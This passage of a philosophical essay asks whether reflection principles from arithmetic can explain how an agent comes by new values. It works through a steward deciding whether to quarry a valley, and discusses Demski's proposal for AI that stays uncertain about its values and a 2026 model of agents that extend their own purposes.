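A realist can go further and derive Desire Reflection from van Fraassen's principle and the desire-as-belief thesis, which says that a rational person desires something exactly as much as she expects it to be good. Suppose the goodness of preserving a certain valley is a fixed but unknown number g. Today the steward's desire to preserve it equals her present estimate of g, and tomorrow her desire will equal her estimate then. By van Fraassen's principle, her present estimate should equal the average of her possible later estimates, so her present desire should equal the average of her possible later desires. On this view she can also acquire a new value by finding out that something is good.

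Many philosophers believe that David Lewis showed the desire-as-belief thesis to be inconsistent with standard decision theory. *Desire, Expectation and Invariance* (2015) argues that Lewis assumed a condition inconsistent with the version of decision theory he used. The paper also refutes every version of the thesis with only two levels of goodness, leaving finer-grained versions open. But the steward would still need evidence about g, and the thesis does not identify a source for it.

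### The valley

The estate includes a remote valley of rock, moss and water. Nobody visits it, no creature there can feel pain, and the steward has made no promises about it. A company asks to quarry the valley and offers a sum of money that would make no difference to anyone's suffering. Neither accepting nor refusing follows from her values.

Let V1 be V plus the endorsement principle for V, which includes the statement "if V endorses preserving the valley, then it is correct to preserve it". V does not endorse preserving the valley, so she can conclude nothing from this statement. The same is true of the corresponding statement about quarrying the valley. V1 therefore has no verdict on the valley, and neither does V2, which adds the endorsement principle for V1, nor any later extension she forms in the same way. The principle certifies the verdicts she already has but does not extend them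 to new subjects.

Reflection on PA is more productive than reflection on V, because Con(PA) is itself a statement about numbers, which are the subject of PA. When the steward reflects on V, she learns more about her own values but nothing about what a valley is worth. She is more like a set theorist who adds Con(ZFC) and is no closer to settling the continuum hypothesis. There are exceptions, such as Ann's promise to Ben about her house, where the verdict depends on arithmetic.

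A counterpart of uniform reflection would not help with the valley either. Suppose V endorses relieving each particular animal's pain. The steward might then conclude that all animals' pain is worth relieving. She would gain a general principle, but it would apply only to cases V had already decided.

She could still refuse the quarry for some other reason, such as a promise to a friend to leave the valley alone. But then she would have no objection once the friend released her from the promise.

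To conclude that the valley doesn't matter because nothing in V counts in its favor, the steward would have to assume the converse of the endorsement principle: if something is correct, then V endorses it. The converse fails in arithmetic, where the Gödel sentence of a consistent theory is true but the theory doesn't prove it. So people can trust PA without believing that it proves every truth. Gödel's theorem does not apply to V, but the steward can likewise trust every verdict she draws from her values and still suspect that they leave something out.

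Designers who give an artificial steward a complete utility function can easily lose this distinction. If the function counts only broken promises and pain, it assigns the valley a value of zero instead of leaving that value open.

### A fixed rule for changing values

The steward could adopt a rule that lets other people influence her values. Once a year, she would ask the ten people she most admires what they care about, and adopt any value that at least seven of them share. If seven of them love wilderness, she will come to value the valley.

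But in a sense, her goal has always been to pursue whatever the rule prescribes, so the specification is still fixed, only one level up. This partly resembles extending PA by a fixed rule, which yields only one larger incomplete theory. But a computer can list that theory's theorems without further information, whereas nobody can work out from the steward's rule what ten people will care about in twenty years. Her values can therefore change in ways that her starting point does not determine.

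A fixed rule need not prevent an agent from acquiring new values. Human brains presumably follow fixed physical laws, and people do acquire new values. It is more troubling that the steward may have no way to judge her rule. If the people she admires become cruel, following the rule would make her cruel too. She could adopt a second rule for revising the first, but she might doubt that one too.

### Uncertainty at every level

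Demski, one of the researchers behind *Understanding Trust*, accepts that such doubts never end. What someone should do depends on her goals and beliefs. But even if we knew both, we could ask how she should use them to reach a decision, and we could question any answer to that as well. Demski therefore suggests designing AI systems to learn about all these levels and remain uncertain at each, instead of treating one as final.

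Demski distinguishes the question of what people value from the question of what they should value. Facts about their brains, or about what they would do in various situations, may answer the first question, but he thinks no such fact settles the second. In his view, there is only a process of revision, in which any particular view can change, including the view of what makes a revision legitimate.

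In practice, people would give the system several rough definitions of human values and point out the flaws in each. For example, we might define someone's values as what she would conclude after thinking for a very long time, but she might go mad first, or her values might drift. People would also comment on how the system reasons about such flaws, and the system would try to generalise from everything they said.

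Demski hopes for a framework that covers all the finite levels and also oversees itself, so that adding another level achieves nothing. He compares this to the size of an infinite set, which does not increase when we add one member. Without self-oversight, one might expect the framework to be just stage ω, with stage ω+1 above it. Gödel's second theorem makes Demski's hope ambitious, but he is not asking for proof, and a logical inductor does come to trust its own later probabilities.

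A reader objected that any such system must rest on some fixed assumptions, so there will be something it cannot revise. Demski replied that a programmable computer also has fixed hardware, but the hardware places few restrictions on the programs it can run. He wants a learning system to have a foundation that restricts it similarly little.

This is a good reply to the complaint about fixed rules, because what stays fixed need not be an opinion about what is valuable. It also gives the steward a reason not to sell the valley for a small profit if she thinks there is a 10% chance that wilderness matters a great deal, especially since nobody could restore the valley afterwards. But she still needs a source for the idea that wilderness might matter, and a way to judge whether 10% is reasonable.

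### Finding more in the old values

The wilderness example may also treat the steward's values too narrowly. Feferman and Strahm unfold the concepts behind a theory, and we can try something similar with values. If the steward is committed to preventing pain in any creature that can feel it, and she learns that crabs can, she ought to care about crabs. The range of things she cares about has grown without her needing a new basic value.

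A defender of this approach could say that the steward cared about pain because she wanted to protect things from harm, and that a quarry harms a valley. This may be true of her, but another steward with the same two values might have cared about pain only because of how it feels, and nothing in the valley feels anything. Both would describe their value as "preventing pain". Feferman and Isaacson differ similarly about the axioms of PA. Unfolding can help someone discover what she cared about all along, but it does not settle which of the two stewards cares about the right thing.

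### Open-ended self-extension

Hegelich, Prenkaj and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension*, connect incompleteness to new purposes much more directly. In their model, an agent's purposes determine which signals it treats as meaningful. As long as these purposes stay fixed, more experience can only bring its performance closer to a ceiling. To get past that ceiling, the agent needs a new purpose. But if it can form new purposes only by combining a finite stock of old ones with "and", "or" and "not", it will run out of new purposes and face a limit again.

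Hegelich and colleagues therefore let the agent extend the language and axioms in which it states its purposes. A successor theory must be consistent and able to describe its predecessor's proofs, and it must settle at least one question that its predecessor could not. The agent finds candidates by examining its failed attempts at proof:

1. It tries to prove or refute a sentence x, and reduces x to several simpler questions whose answers would settle it.
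2. It gets stuck on some of these questions.
3. If its theory does not decide x, then there is at least one simpler question, b, that the theory does not decide either. Otherwise the answers would settle x.
4. Adding b gives one successor, and adding not-b gives another.

The agent generally cannot tell whether b is undecidable or just hard to decide. If b is decidable, one of the two successors will be inconsistent, so Hegelich and colleagues recommend exploring several candidates in parallel and dropping those that fail.

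This is a sensible way to find out which questions a theory leaves open, but it gives no reason to prefer one answer to another. For example, let x be the Gödel sentence of PA. PA proves that x is equivalent to Con(PA), so the agent can take Con(PA) as b. If PA is consistent, both PA plus Con(PA) and PA plus not-Con(PA) pass all the tests. The second is unsound, but the agent will never find a contradiction in it. Someone who trusts PA can reject it immediately. The tests leave out this trust, which is what made reflection principles a promising model for values.

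Hegelich and colleagues acknowledge that their system determines which successors are available but not which one the agent adopts. In their view, this makes the agent autonomous rather than arbitrary. They could require successors to be sound, but to apply that requirement to purposes, they would have to say what makes a purpose correct.

The agent in Hegelich and colleagues' system also has one purpose that it cannot revise by the same process. Its designers give it a directive to look for new purposes whenever the existing ones stop producing progress. Hegelich and colleagues argue that the agent needs this directive before it learns anything, because learning already requires some purpose.

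They also prove a limit on what any fixed program can do alone, measuring novelty by Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest-program length. Suppose a fixed program starts from a fixed state, receives no input and produces one theory after another. Running it for long enough prints the first n theories, so we can specify them all with the program's text and the number n. For a million theories, storing n takes about 40 bits with their method of coding. If each theory added even one bit of novelty, we would need about a million bits. So no such program can keep producing novelty at a steady rate.

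Connecting a finite number of such agents does not remove the limit, because together they amount to another fixed program. Hegelich and colleagues therefore rely on a shared memory that can grow without bound, and on agents with different purposes that notice different things in their surroundings. A single program could simulate all the agents and a memory that starts out blank, so the memory is not enough by itself and the new information has to come from outside.

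That seems right for the steward as well, who would not have learned to value wilderness by examining her views on promises and pain. But Kolmogorov complexity measures information, not value. An agent that tossed a coin at every stage to choose between b and not-b would add about one unpredictable bit each time, which satisfies the weaker of the two conditions for novelty that Hegelich and colleagues consider. Values the steward chose by tossing coins would therefore also count as new under that condition.
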